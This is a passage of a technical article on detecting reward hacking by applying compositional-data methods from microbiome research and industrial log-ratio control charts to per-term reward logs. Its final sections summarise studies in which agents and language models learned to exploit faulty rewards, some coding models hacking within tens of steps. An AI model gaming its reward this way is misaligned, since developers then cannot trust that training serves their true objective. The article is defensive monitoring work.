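The proportionality coefficient ρ runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect proportionality. If three reward terms fluctuate independently and equally, ρ is −0.5 for every pair, which falsely suggests a trade-off. Correlating their clr values gives the same false result. Like the plain log-ratio variance, proportionality is therefore little help to a developer who suspects that one reward term grows at the expense of another.

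Gloor and colleagues recommend these measures for finding related bacteria, and log-ratio methods for every other step of the analysis. They concede that finding the best general way to measure correlation in compositional data is still an open problem.

### What changes when someone measures the total

In 2017 Vandeputte and colleagues at the Raes laboratory combined sequencing with flow cytometry, which counts cells as they pass a detector one at a time. On average, they counted 65 per cent fewer bacteria per gram of stool in 29 patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, than in 66 healthy people. If the total fell that much, a species whose numbers stayed the same would nearly triple its share. *Count your blessings* describes the low total as a key feature of the disturbed gut community in Crohn's disease, and sequencing alone could not have revealed it.

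Morton and colleagues give a simpler example of a conclusion that changed. They collected 32 saliva samples from volunteers before and after brushing their teeth, and measured both the shares of bacteria and the number of cells. By share, *Actinomyces* increased significantly after brushing and *Haemophilus* decreased. By cell count, *Actinomyces* did not increase. Brushing removed bacteria overall, especially *Haemophilus*, which lives on the outside of the film on teeth, while *Actinomyces* clings to the tooth surface. With or without the cell counts, the log-ratio of the two correctly showed that *Actinomyces* had increased relative to *Haemophilus*, but not which of them had changed.

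Log-ratios can also miss a large change. In *Quantifying Live Microbial Load in Human Saliva Samples over Time*, oral hygiene greatly reduced the number of bacteria in saliva while the composition stayed nearly the same. The equivalent in training would be a model that gets worse on all its reward terms at once.

Measuring the total does not always change the result. Tito, Verbandt and colleagues (2024), in *Microbiome confounders and quantitative profiling challenge predicted microbial targets in colorectal cancer*, studied 589 patients having a colonoscopy or bowel surgery. The total number of bacteria did not differ between patients with cancer, with polyps and with neither. *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, which many studies have linked to bowel cancer, was more common in the cancer patients, but the association disappeared after adjustment for gut inflammation, both in shares and in absolute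 amounts. Reanalysing the percentages could not have revealed this confounder, because it was a property of the patients.

Few studies count cells, so some researchers have tried to predict the total from the shares. In *Fecal microbial load is a major determinant of gut microbiome variation* (2024), Nishijima and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to do this and applied it to 34,539 samples. For several diseases, the predicted total explained the changes in patients' bacteria better than the disease did. Adjusting for the predicted total made most links between species and disease much less statistically significant.

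As the toy example shows, the same shares are compatible with any total, so such a model has to rely on biological regularities that may not hold elsewhere. *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis* (Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) brings together 35 studies that had measured the total, with more than 15,000 samples. On more than half of the external datasets, the models did worse than always guessing the average. Even on the original test data, they explained only about 30 per cent of the variance. The measured differences in Crohn's disease show that the total can be a confounder, but it remains unclear how often it is.

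### Every change is relative to something

Without a total, a researcher can say only that a species changed relative to something else. Morton and colleagues call that something else a "reference frame", a term from physics, where an object's speed depends on what you measure it against. In a log-ratio of two species, the reference is the species in the denominator. In the centred log-ratio, it is the geometric mean of all the species.

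When one part rises, every other part therefore appears to fall, as correctness and format did when brevity doubled. The effect is larger when there are fewer parts. If one of 50 species grows a hundredfold and the rest stay the same, the clr values of the rest drop by ln(100)/50, or 0.09, which looks like a 9 per cent decline. If one of three reward terms grows a hundredfold and the other two stay the same, their clr values drop by 1.54, which looks like a 78 per cent decline.

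Anyone who reads clr values as absolute changes is making a specific guess about the total. Nixon, Gloor and Silverman (2024), in *Beyond Normalization*, worked out that the guess is

total = 1 / (geometric mean of the shares)

up to a constant factor. When brevity doubled, the geometric mean of the shares fell from 0.262 to 0.254, which implies that the total rose by 3 per cent. It actually rose by 30 per cent. The difference between the logarithms of 1.30 and 1.03 is 0.231, exactly the amount by which the clr values of correctness and format seemed to fall.

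In the Crohn's disease data, the clr implied that patients had considerably more bacteria than healthy people, but they had 65 per cent fewer. Nixon and colleagues also simulated an antibiotic that reduced four of 20 species and left the other 16 unchanged. The true total fell by 12 per cent, while the clr implied a rise of 3 per cent. They applied five standard programs, including ALDEx2, which used the clr. Gloor and colleagues had recommended ALDEx2 in 2017 for bringing false positives close to zero. With large samples, more than three quarters of the differences the five programs reported were false.

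More data made the results worse, because the programs gave a slightly wrong answer with smaller and smaller margins of error. *Scale Reliant Inference* (2022), which laid the groundwork for this research, calls this kind of error "unacknowledged bias". The remedy is to replace the single guess about the total with a range. The default that Nixon and colleagues recommend for ALDEx2 assumes a 95 per cent probability that the guess about the change in the total is right to within a factor of two. A species counts as changed only if the evidence holds up across that range. In a comparison of two yeast strains, 68 per cent of genes seemed to differ when the analysis allowed for no uncertainty about the total, and 12 per cent when it allowed for half the recommended amount. Nobody knows the correct proportion, so some of the differences that disappeared may have been real.

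Another solution is to choose a better reference. Morton and colleagues reanalysed a study of eczema that had found no significant change in the share of *Malassezia*, a yeast that lives on skin. They used the bacterium *P. acnes* as the reference and found that the ratio of *Malassezia globosa* to *P. acnes* was higher in the inflamed skin. The result held in a second dataset, but a decline in *P. acnes* would explain it just as well as an increase in *M. globosa*.

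### Zeros

Most species have a count of zero in many samples, and zero has no logarithm. As Friedman and Alm explain, a zero can mean that the species was absent or too rare to turn up among the reads, and the data do not show which. The usual solution is to replace zeros with a small number or add a small number, called a pseudocount, to every count.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose a model solves none of 16 problems at one step of training and one of 16 at a later step, while the term in the denominator of the log-ratio stays the same. If 0.001 replaces the zero, the log-ratio rises by ln(0.0625/0.001), which is 4.14. If 0.01 replaces it, the rise is 1.83. Pseudocounts, here added to both the successes and the failures, give still other answers:

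| Treatment of zero | Rise from 0 to 1 in 16 | Rise from 1 to 2 in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0.001 | 4.14 | 0.69 |
| Replace with 0.01 | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| Add 0.5 to each count | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Add 1 to each count | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The model solved one more problem each time. With the smallest replacement value, the first success looks six times as important as the second, and an alarm set to trigger at a change of 2 would go off only in the first row.

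Fixed pseudocounts also create false correlations. If two rare species are both missing from a set of samples, adding one to their counts gives each a share of about 1 in 1,000 in a sample with 1,000 reads and 1 in 10,000 in a sample with 10,000. The two shares rise and fall together as the number of reads varies. SparCC avoids this by drawing the shares at random from the range of values the counts allow. Replacing zeros can also make unchanged species look changed, and *Testing for differential abundance in compositional counts data* (2019) shows that the resulting rate of false positives can be unacceptably high.

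Many researchers leave rare species out. Some studies keep every species that occurs in at least 10 per cent of the samples, while others require more than 60 per cent, according to Kajihara and Hynson (2024) in *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*. Silverman, Washburne and colleagues (2017), in *A phylogenetic transform enhances analysis of compositional microbiota data*, prefer to keep the rare species and give them less weight. Experts disagree on how serious the problem is. Lovell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that there was no simple general remedy, and Gloor and colleagues wrote in 2017 that acceptable methods existed. Vera Pawlowsky-Glahn and Juan José Egozcue co-wrote both papers.

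### Different programs, different bacteria

Programs that look for differences between two groups of samples often disagree because there are so many choices to make. Morton and colleagues ran two of these programs, both designed for compositional data, on the toothbrushing data. ALDEx2 found no change in any of the bacteria, although the cell counts had fallen greatly. ANCOM, which compares each species with others assumed to be stable, found several changes, including one in *Veillonella*, whose absolute numbers had not changed significantly. Morton and colleagues suspect that the choice of reference caused this result.

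Nixon and colleagues tested programs on data from an experiment with 1,600 gene variants, of which 27 were known to help cells grow in the presence of a toxin. At a sample size of ten, the widely used program DESeq2 reported about 1,500 variants as significant. ALDEx2, set to allow a very wide range for the total, reported no false positives but found only five of the 27.

In *Not every gene is special*, Dos Santos, Murariu and colleagues (2026) repeated such a comparison on 11 datasets. Each dataset was tested 100 times. Each time, they assigned the samples to two groups at random, so that no real differences remained, and then inserted artificial differences into about 5 per cent of the genes or species. No program combined a low rate of false discoveries with a high chance of finding the inserted differences. Allowing for uncertainty about the total reduced the false discoveries, but a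 difference then had to be larger for the program to report it. Gloor and Silverman, who develop ALDEx2, co-wrote both this study and *Beyond Normalization*, so reporting this drawback of their own method counts in the study's favour.

### What a reward log keeps

Biologists work with shares because sequencing gives only shares, and counting cells costs extra. A reward log already contains the total and the average of every term, so dividing by the total is unnecessary and discards information that the biologists above worked hard to recover.

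A developer who uses log-ratios can keep that information by also plotting the logarithm of the total. The total and K − 1 log-ratios are enough to reconstruct the raw averages of all K terms. In the earlier example, the logarithm of the total rises by 0.262 if brevity doubles and falls by 0.431 if correctness and format halve.

Each term can also be compared with its own average at the start of training, which is in the training log and doesn't depend on the other terms. If only brevity doubles, the log-ratio of correctness to its starting average stays at zero. Zeros in the data cause as much trouble here as in gut studies, especially for rewards that are either 0 or 1, but the raw average of such a reward can be plotted without taking a logarithm.

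## Log-ratio control charts for industrial mixtures, applied to reward logs

Factories that make asphalt, muesli or medicine measure the make-up of their products repeatedly so that engineers can quickly detect changes in the mix. The engineers use control charts, which plot a statistic for each new sample and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. Most charts for mixtures now use log-ratios, so they are the nearest existing model for a detector that monitors reward terms. The field is small. *Monitoring the Ratio of Two Normal Variables and Compositional Data*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, reviewed 19 studies of such charts from 1997 to 2023.

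### The T-squared chart

The standard chart for several measurements at once uses a statistic called Hotelling's T². Vives-Mestres, Daunis-i-Estadella and Martín-Fernández, in *Individual T2 Control Chart for Compositional Data*, adapted it to mixtures. Engineers first collect samples during a baseline period in which the process runs normally, and convert each sample to its ilr coordinates, of which there are two for three components. From these they calculate the mean z̄ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate usually varies and how the coordinates vary together. For every later sample z they compute

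T² = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄)

With a single coordinate, T² is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, so a value of 9 means the sample is three standard deviations from the mean. With two uncorrelated coordinates, T² is the sum of this ratio for each coordinate. If the coordinates usually rise and fall together, a sample in which one rises and the other falls gets a higher T².

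The limit depends on how many false alarms the engineers will accept. For three components whose mean and covariance they know exactly, a false-alarm probability of α per sample gives a limit of −2 ln α, which is 10.6 for α = 0.005. The average run length, which is the average number of samples before a false alarm, is then 200.

A baseline gives only estimates of the mean and covariance, so the limit has to be higher. With d coordinates and n baseline samples it is

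limit = F × d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d))

where F is the value that an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. For three components and α = 0.005, the limit is 16.0 after 20 baseline samples, 12.3 after 50 and 11.0 after 200.

The covariance matrix corrects a weakness of the Aitchison distance, which is the same whether a tiny, noisy term doubles or a large, steady one does. Suppose that correctness and brevity normally fluctuate by 5 per cent and format by 50 per cent, all independently. The Aitchison distance is 0.566 whether brevity or format doubles. T² is 97 if brevity doubles and 1.9 if format does, so only the doubling of brevity raises an alarm.

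### Tests on simulated and real mixtures

Engineers who apply T² to the percentages themselves usually drop one component, because the percentages have a constant sum and their full covariance matrix can't be inverted. Vives-Mestres and colleagues compared this ordinary chart with their log-ratio chart on simulated three-part mixtures, with both limits set for an average run length of 200 samples before a false alarm. The ordinary chart averaged 191 samples when the three parts were equal on average, but only 49 when one part made up 92 per cent of the mixture. The log-ratio chart stayed near 200 throughout.

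The simulation was almost bound to favour the log-ratio chart, because the simulated log-ratios followed the normal distribution that the chart assumes. Still, the simulation shows that the ordinary chart is likely to go wrong near the edge of the possible range, where its ellipse of normal values includes impossible mixtures, such as ones with more than 100 per cent of the main component. A reward in which one term supplies nine tenths of the total would be near that edge.

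Their industrial example consists of 56 samples of particles from a European plant, divided by weight into large, medium and small. A typical sample has 5.4 per cent large, 89.0 per cent medium and 5.6 per cent small particles. The two charts disagreed on four samples:

| Sample | Large | Medium | Small | Log-ratio T² (limit 10.47) | Alarm on the ordinary chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 93.6 | 1.0 | 13.26 | No |
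| 26 | 7.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 3.97 | Yes |
| 45 | 10.9 | 82.2 | 6.9 | 3.94 | Yes |
| 52 | 9.6 | 80.6 | 9.8 | 3.37 | Yes |

In sample 1, the ratio of medium to small particles is 94, about six times the typical 16. The ordinary chart missed this because the share of small particles fell by only a few percentage points, from 5.6 to 1.0 per cent. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary chart raised its three alarms only with normal variation estimated from the differences between successive samples. With the same kind of covariance estimate as the log-ratio chart, it raised none. The paper also offers no independent evidence that anything was wrong with sample 1.

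A later example from a drug factory is more convincing, because the factory's staff looked for causes. In *Signal Interpretation in Hotelling's T2 Control Chart for Compositional Data* (2015), the same three statisticians reanalysed the levels of seven impurities in 167 lots of a drug, with 29 earlier lots as the baseline. The ordinary chart flagged 50 lots and the log-ratio chart flagged 22, including 20 that both flagged. Quality staff had found two causes of the poor performance and fixed them before lot 135, and the log-ratio chart flagged no lots after that.

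Most of the extra alarms on the ordinary chart came from lots with normal ratios. Lot 68, for example, had high levels of nearly every impurity, so its T² on the ordinary chart was 418 against a limit of 68, but the log-ratio chart raised no alarm. Vives-Mestres and colleagues count this as an advantage because they assume the total amount of impurity was not important, though it might matter to a patient.

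### Finding the ratio behind an alarm

T² is a single number, so an alarm does not show what changed. To find out, the 2015 paper calculates T² separately for every log-ratio that compares one group of components with another, and picks the log-ratio with the largest value. Three components allow six comparisons: three between pairs, and three between one component and the other two. Four components allow 25, seven allow 966 and ten allow 28,501. In the drug factory, the same log-ratio, impurities A and C against D and F, had the largest T² in 12 of the 22 alarms.

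A developer who watches only pairwise log-ratios can miss an abnormal sample. In the paper's example, the three parts are normally about equal, and a sample with shares of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28 has a T² of 39.6, far above the limit. The ratio of the first two parts usually varies a lot, while their combined ratio to the third hardly varies. Using the paper's covariances, no pair has a T² above 1.3, but comparing the third part with the other two gives a T² of 21.

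Vives-Mestres and colleagues also simulated mixtures of 12 components and shifted between one and four of them. When one component shifted, the top-ranked ratio always included it. The top-ranked ratio included all the shifted components in at least 92 per cent of cases when two shifted, 67 to 77 per cent when three shifted, and 62 to 66 per cent when four shifted. They advise looking at the five or ten highest-ranked ratios and noting which components keep appearing. *Analyzing out-of-control signals of T2 control chart for compositional data* (2024) instead trains a neural network to interpret the alarms.

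### Slow drift

The T² chart judges each sample by itself, so it is slow to notice a small change that lasts. A moving-average chart adds up the evidence. It keeps a running vector

Wₜ = r(zₜ − z̄) + (1 − r)Wₜ₋₁

in which r, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest sample, and applies the T² formula to W with a correspondingly smaller covariance matrix. A small r gives the chart a long memory.

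*Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (Nguyen, Heuchenne and Tran, 2022) reports how long this chart takes to detect lasting shifts in a three-part mixture. The table below compares its figures with new calculations for the T² chart. Both charts have an average run length of 200 when nothing changes. The size of a shift is the square root of the T² it would produce without noise.

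| Size of shift | Samples to alarm, T² | Samples to alarm, moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 171 | 64.6 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 26.4 |
| 1.0 | 42 | 9.9 |
| 2.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The moving-average figures somewhat overstate performance, because each uses the value of r that works best for that size of shift, which nobody knows in advance. But the advantage for small shifts is large, and exploits that a model learns gradually would begin as small shifts.

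### Simpler charts and newer methods

Russell Boyles's *Using the chi-square statistic to monitor compositional process data*, the 1997 study that opened the field, recommends a simpler chart. It works with the shares x and their baseline averages π:

X² = (x₁ − π₁)²/π₁ + (x₂ − π₂)²/π₂ + …

Boyles showed that, with an adjustment to the degrees of freedom, this statistic can monitor compositions in general. According to Vives-Mestres and colleagues, he found that a T² chart of log-ratios was more sensitive but thought the calculations impractical on many shop floors. Computers have removed that objection, but the X² chart still has the advantages that it accepts zeros and is little affected by changes in tiny terms. In the running example, the doubling of brevity gives an X² of 0.124, whereas doubling a term worth 0.1 per cent of the reward would give about 0.001.

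If all of a reward's terms are of reasonable size, the chi-square chart may well be enough to raise an alarm. It is less useful for explaining the alarm, because a change in one term also changes the shares of terms that stayed the same.

Other statisticians look for when a series changed. *Change Point Detection for Compositional Multivariate Data* (Prabuchandran, Singh and colleagues, 2019) fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares, to the data before and after each possible change point and tests whether two distributions fit clearly better than one. *Sequential change-point detection for compositional time series with exogenous variables* (Liu and Andrews, 2024) models a single proportion, such as the share of Covid-19 tests that are positive, and allows it to depend on its own past values and on outside influences.

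Their follow-up, *Nonparametric Sequential Change-point Detection on High Order Compositional Time Series Models* (2025), compares the whole distribution of new values with that of an initial stretch, so it can detect changes that don't affect the average. It found a change in the monthly share of car crashes that involved alcohol, after alcohol prices changed around August 2019. For rewards, an outside influence might be prompt difficulty. But the method needs a series that is stable until the change and a change-free initial stretch, and training doesn't provide either by default.

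### A detector for reward terms

Transferred to a reward log, the procedure has six steps.

1. At every training step, average each reward term over the batch, without its weight.
2. Calculate one log-ratio fewer than there are terms, for example the logarithm of each term divided by the last one.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of these log-ratios over a baseline.
4. For each new step, compute T² and its moving-average version, and compare them with their limits.
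5. After an alarm, rank all the possible ratios by their own T², then check the raw averages to see which terms rose and which fell.
6. Read a sample of the model's outputs and measure the true objective.

The ilr formulas are not needed here, because T² is the same for any set of log-ratios that contains the same information. The covariance matrix compensates for the choice of set. Vives-Mestres and colleagues criticise Boyles for dividing by the last component because this distorts distances, but the choice of divisor does not change T².

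Suppose that the averages for correctness, brevity and format each fluctuate independently by 5 per cent during a baseline of 50 steps, which gives a control limit for T² of 12.3. If brevity doubles, T² rises to 128. The comparison of brevity with the other two terms accounts for all 128, while the two pairs that include brevity give 96 each and correctness against format gives zero. On average, a sudden rise in brevity must reach 24 per cent to trigger an alarm. A lasting rise of 6 per cent is a shift of about size 1, which the T² chart takes about 42 steps to detect and a well-tuned moving-average chart about 10.

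The usual rate of one false alarm in 200 steps is too high for long runs. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and a run of that length would produce an average of 52 false alarms. The limit would have to be 18.5 to average one false alarm over the whole run, even with a perfectly known baseline.

### Weights and zero points

Fixed term weights do not affect the detector. If the first of two terms stays at 0.5 while the second rises from 0.5 to 0.8, their log-ratio changes by ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, whatever the weights. The second term's share rises by 11.5 percentage points if the weights are equal, but by only 4.7 points if its weight is a tenth of the first term's. A developer can therefore use the same log-ratio limits for runs with different weights, if the terms behave the same way.

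Log-ratios do depend on where each term has its zero. Suppose the designers add 1 to the second term for every answer. The second term now rises from 1.5 to 1.8, and the log-ratio moves by only 0.18. Training is unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and the constant cancels. With other algorithms too, a constant added once to every episode does not change which policy is best, although a constant added at every time step does, because it rewards long episodes.

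The T² chart partly corrects this, because the constant also shrinks the logarithm's ordinary fluctuations. If both terms normally fluctuate by 0.025, T² is 44 without the constant and 12 with it. Before using log-ratios, a developer has to decide which value of each term counts as zero, which is obvious for a pass rate but not for a judge's score on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Penalties

When scores can be negative, the analyst has to choose a new zero point, because log-ratios need positive values. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), an answer receives +0.5 if its format is valid and −0.5 otherwise, so the average is negative when fewer than half the answers are valid. In *Think Twice* (2025), a well-formed answer receives 0 and a malformed one receives a penalty, so the format term's average can never be positive.

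Developers could repair such a term in several ways. The table shows how much the term's logarithm changes under each repair when the share of valid answers rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and from 98 to 99 per cent, with scores of +0.5 and −0.5.

| Treatment | 60 to 90 per cent | 98 to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average as it is | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| Add 0.5, which gives the share of valid answers | 0.41 | 0.01 |
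| Add 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Use the share of invalid answers | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Divide valid by invalid answers | 1.79 | 0.70 |

GRPO would train the same model in every row. For scores with a fixed minimum, a reasonable default is to add just enough to bring the lowest possible score to zero. This doesn't work for a penalty with no fixed minimum, such as a deduction for every extra word, because any constant is then arbitrary.

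Reversing the sign of a penalty turns it into a positive amount of bad behaviour. This measure is sensitive to rare failures, but it becomes zero, which has no logarithm, when the model stops failing. For any term with only two values, the ratio of valid to invalid answers has the advantage of not depending on how the designers coded the score, but its logarithm is undefined when all answers are valid or all are invalid.

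Penalties without a minimum are probably best left out of the log-ratios, with their raw averages added to the T² formula as extra variables. The formula does not require all its inputs to be of the same kind. Taking the exponential of every average would make them all positive, but the logarithm would undo it, and each log-ratio would just be the difference between two raw averages.

### A baseline that moves

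Training is supposed to change the model, whereas a factory is supposed to produce the same mixture every day. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, explain that when a reward has one term for format and one for correctness, the model quickly learns the format, which is much easier, and neglects its reasoning. They state this as a general observation, without measuring it. *Agent World Model* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, measured format errors. These soon fell to a low level with a reward for correct format, but stayed above 20 per cent even after 50 steps without one.

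This pattern did not hold when Han and colleagues trained two base models, which had not learned to follow instructions. The models never mastered the format, and their reward was still below 0.1 after 300 steps. An early rise in a format term is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues describe it as reward hacking, but the agents in *Agent World Model* completed more tasks with the format reward than without it.

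A baseline taken early in training can make the detector raise false alarms or miss exploits. Suppose format rises from 0.2 to 0.98 over the first 50 steps and correctness from 0.3 to 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio of format to correctness then climbs from −0.41 to 0.67. If the baseline covers only the first few steps, its mean is soon out of date, and the chart raises false alarms for the rest of the run. If it covers all 50, the climb inflates the covariance. A steady climb of 1.08 adds a standard deviation of 0.31, so if the ordinary noise is 0.05, a later exploit has to be about six times as large to cause an alarm as it would without the climb.

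The noise also changes during training, but T² assumes a constant covariance. Nguyen and colleagues stress this weakness in their review. If an average of 5 per cent of 512 independent answers are correct, the logarithm of the batch's success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.04 at 60 per cent. Limits set from early training would therefore be much too wide later.

A better baseline is an earlier run with the same model, prompts and reward code that the developer has checked against the true objective and found free of gaming. Comparing step 300 of the new run with step 300 of the reference run cancels out the normal order in which the terms are learned. Several reference runs with different random seeds would also show how much variation to expect at each stage. These runs take a lot of compute, and a new model or set of prompts may learn at a different pace, which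 would look like a change in the mix. An alternative that needs less compute is to start the baseline after the easy terms have levelled off, provided that someone checks the outputs from that period. Some training set-ups help with this, such as that of the theory-of-mind study with scores of ±0.5, which first trained its models on examples until 95 per cent of their answers had a valid format.

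Designers can also remove the most obvious exploit from the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned points for format while getting the problems wrong, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct. The average format reward then cannot exceed the share of correct answers, so its log-ratio to correctness stays at or below zero. A rise in that ratio means only that a larger share of the correct answers is well formatted.

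### Successive steps resemble each other

Control charts usually assume independent samples, but one training step changes a policy only slightly, so a step with unusually short answers tends to be followed by another. This dependence, called autocorrelation, affects both the rate of false alarms and the ability to detect shifts, as Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) note in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*.

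The size of the effect depends on how the developer estimates the covariance. Suppose each log-ratio has a correlation of 0.8 with its value one step earlier. An estimate from the differences between successive steps, like the one that produced three alarms in the particle data, gives only a fifth of the true variance, so every T² is five times too large. With three terms and a limit of 10.6, the share of steps with a false alarm rises from 0.5 to 35 per cent. The ordinary covariance avoids this if the baseline is long, though its alarms come in clusters. But 50 steps with a correlation of 0.8 estimate the mean only about as precisely as six independent steps. The effect is larger for moving-average charts, because they accumulate the correlated errors. With r = 0.1, the true variance of W is about six times the value from the formula.

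*Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) describes two common remedies for correlation over time: chart the original data with limits that allow for the correlation, or fit a time-series model and chart its prediction errors. The review by Nguyen and colleagues reports that charting prediction errors worked better for compositions. However, this method can make exploits harder to catch, because the errors show little of a lasting shift. If the model predicts each value from the last one with a factor of 0.8, only a fifth of the shift remains in the errors after the first step. A simpler remedy is to chart every twentieth step, which reduces the correlation to 0.01 but delays the alarm.

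### Charting the total as well

On high-speed trains, several batteries connected in parallel supply the onboard systems, and healthy batteries contribute equally. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Electric Battery Systems on High-Speed Trains* (Capezza, Cesaro and colleagues, 2025) monitors the batteries' relative contributions and shows that the false alarm rate stays under control as the total load varies. Ignoring the total load makes sense there because it depends on how much power the train needs, not on the state of the batteries. That reason doesn't apply to training, where the total reward depends on the model.

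When the total matters, Vives-Mestres and colleagues suggest adding it to the chart as another variable. For rewards, it is even simpler to apply T² to the logarithms of all the raw averages. This gives exactly the same T² as charting the log-ratios together with the logarithm of the terms' geometric mean. Once the chart includes the overall level, using log-ratios therefore doesn't affect whether it raises an alarm and only helps explain the alarm.

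With three terms that each fluctuate independently by 5 per cent and a long baseline, the two versions of the chart give these values of T²:

| Change | Log-ratios only (limit 10.6) | Logarithms of all averages (limit 12.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity doubles | 128 | 192 |
| Correctness and format halve | 128 | 384 |
| Every term falls by a fifth | 0 | 60 |

An alarm on both charts means the mix has changed. An alarm only on the chart of all averages suggests the terms have moved together, perhaps because the prompts became harder or the model got worse at everything. Rerunning an earlier version of the model on the new prompts would distinguish between these two causes.

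## Nine faulty rewards in simulators of traffic, pandemics, a video game and insulin dosing

A reward log can reveal an exploit only if the exploit changes something in the log. Nine cases for checking how often that happens come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early systematic study of reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in four simulators, then scored them on the true objective. The study is dated, since it includes no language models and one of its networks has only four hidden units. But the researchers introduced the faults themselves, so there is little doubt about what each reward left out.

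### The simulators

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. On one road, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. On another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration, to limit carbon emissions.

In the pandemic simulator, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep a town's five-stage restrictions. The true objective combines public health, the economy and the political damage from restrictions.

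*Riverraid* is an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. The true objective was to survive while flying smoothly in one experiment and to maximize the game's own score in another.

The last simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the agent decides how much insulin to give. Pan and colleagues adopt the perspective of a patient with little money, so the true objective is to minimize expected cost, including the cost of hospital visits.

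### Three kinds of fault

A misweighted reward contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. If the penalty on acceleration is too small, for example, the cars may emit more carbon than the designers wanted.

A reward has an ontological fault when it uses the wrong measure for a concept. Average speed and average commute time are both plausible measures of congestion, but one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose twenty cars drive on a highway at 20 metres per second while one car merges at 15, so the average speed is 19.8. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the others no longer have to brake and can drive at 22, and the average rises to 21.0. But the average time to travel one kilometre rises from 51 to 72 seconds, even if the simulation ends after ten minutes and counts the stuck car's trip as only 600 seconds. Larger networks did learn to stop the merging cars.

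A reward has a scope fault when it takes measurements over too narrow a range. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

### Sudden changes of behaviour

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more of the faulty reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour. In most of the cases they checked, the faulty and true rewards were still positively correlated, so a good correlation gives little assurance that the true reward won't fall.

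Training time and the precision of the agent's control also affected the true reward. In the smooth-flying experiment, larger networks did no harm, but longer training lowered the true reward after an initial rise. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the faulty reward stayed about the same, so a developer watching only the total faulty reward would not have noticed the drop.

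"Sudden" here means that a somewhat larger network behaved very differently from a smaller one that was trained separately. It does not mean that an agent changed abruptly during training, which is what a control chart would need to detect. Later experiments with language models have examined change during training directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first trained on data containing some hacks went from almost no hacking to exploiting the reward within 100 training steps, and some peaked at 80 to 90 per cent. Without that earlier training, only two of eight models learned to hack.

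The rise is not always steady. The coding models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tried to hack and failed for about ten steps, went back to solving problems honestly, and then hacked successfully from about step 25. This happened with all five random seeds for both models. A baseline taken from steps 10 to 25 would look clean even though the exploit was about to start.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. In 325 coding runs, the onset varied with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, and even between repeated runs with the same settings. The initial rate of hacking did not determine it. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset in a model about seven times as large. The average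 error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. *SimHack* shows that some of the timing is predictable, but only for a known loophole that already has a detector.

### What the logged terms would show

Pan and colleagues published total rewards but not logs of each term. The last column of this table is therefore a new inference from their descriptions, and nobody has tested it on real logs.

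| Simulator | Fault | Kind | True reward | Likely effect on the logged terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No fall | Acceleration may rise relative to commute time |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Sudden fall | Lane changes rise relative to commute time |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Measure | Sudden fall | Speed rises and braking probably falls |
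| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall | Speed near the merge rises |
| Pandemic | Health cost weighted too low | Weights | No fall | Health cost may rise relative to restrictions |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Sudden fall | Both logged costs fall |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth movement weighted too low | Weights | No fall | Jerky movement may rise relative to survival |
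| *Riverraid* | Survival with few shots replaces score | Measure | No fall | Shots fall relative to survival |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Gradual fall | One term, so no ratio |

Log-ratios work best for the lane changes. Suppose the penalty is 1.0 for commute time and 0.2 for lane changes, but the designers mistakenly give lane changes a weight of 0.1. A larger network cuts the commute penalty to 0.9 by changing lanes three times as often. The faulty reward improves from −1.02 to −0.96, while the true reward falls from −1.2 to −1.5. Lane changes' share of the total faulty penalty rises only from 2 to 6 per cent, which would be easy to overlook, but the log-ratio of lane changes to commute time rises by 1.20 whatever the weights.

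The developer would still have to decide whether the shift was bad. That depends on the correct weights, and a developer who knew them would have used them. The other three misweighted rewards might produce similar shifts. In those cases the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, so an alarm would have been false, at least for agents trained no longer than these.

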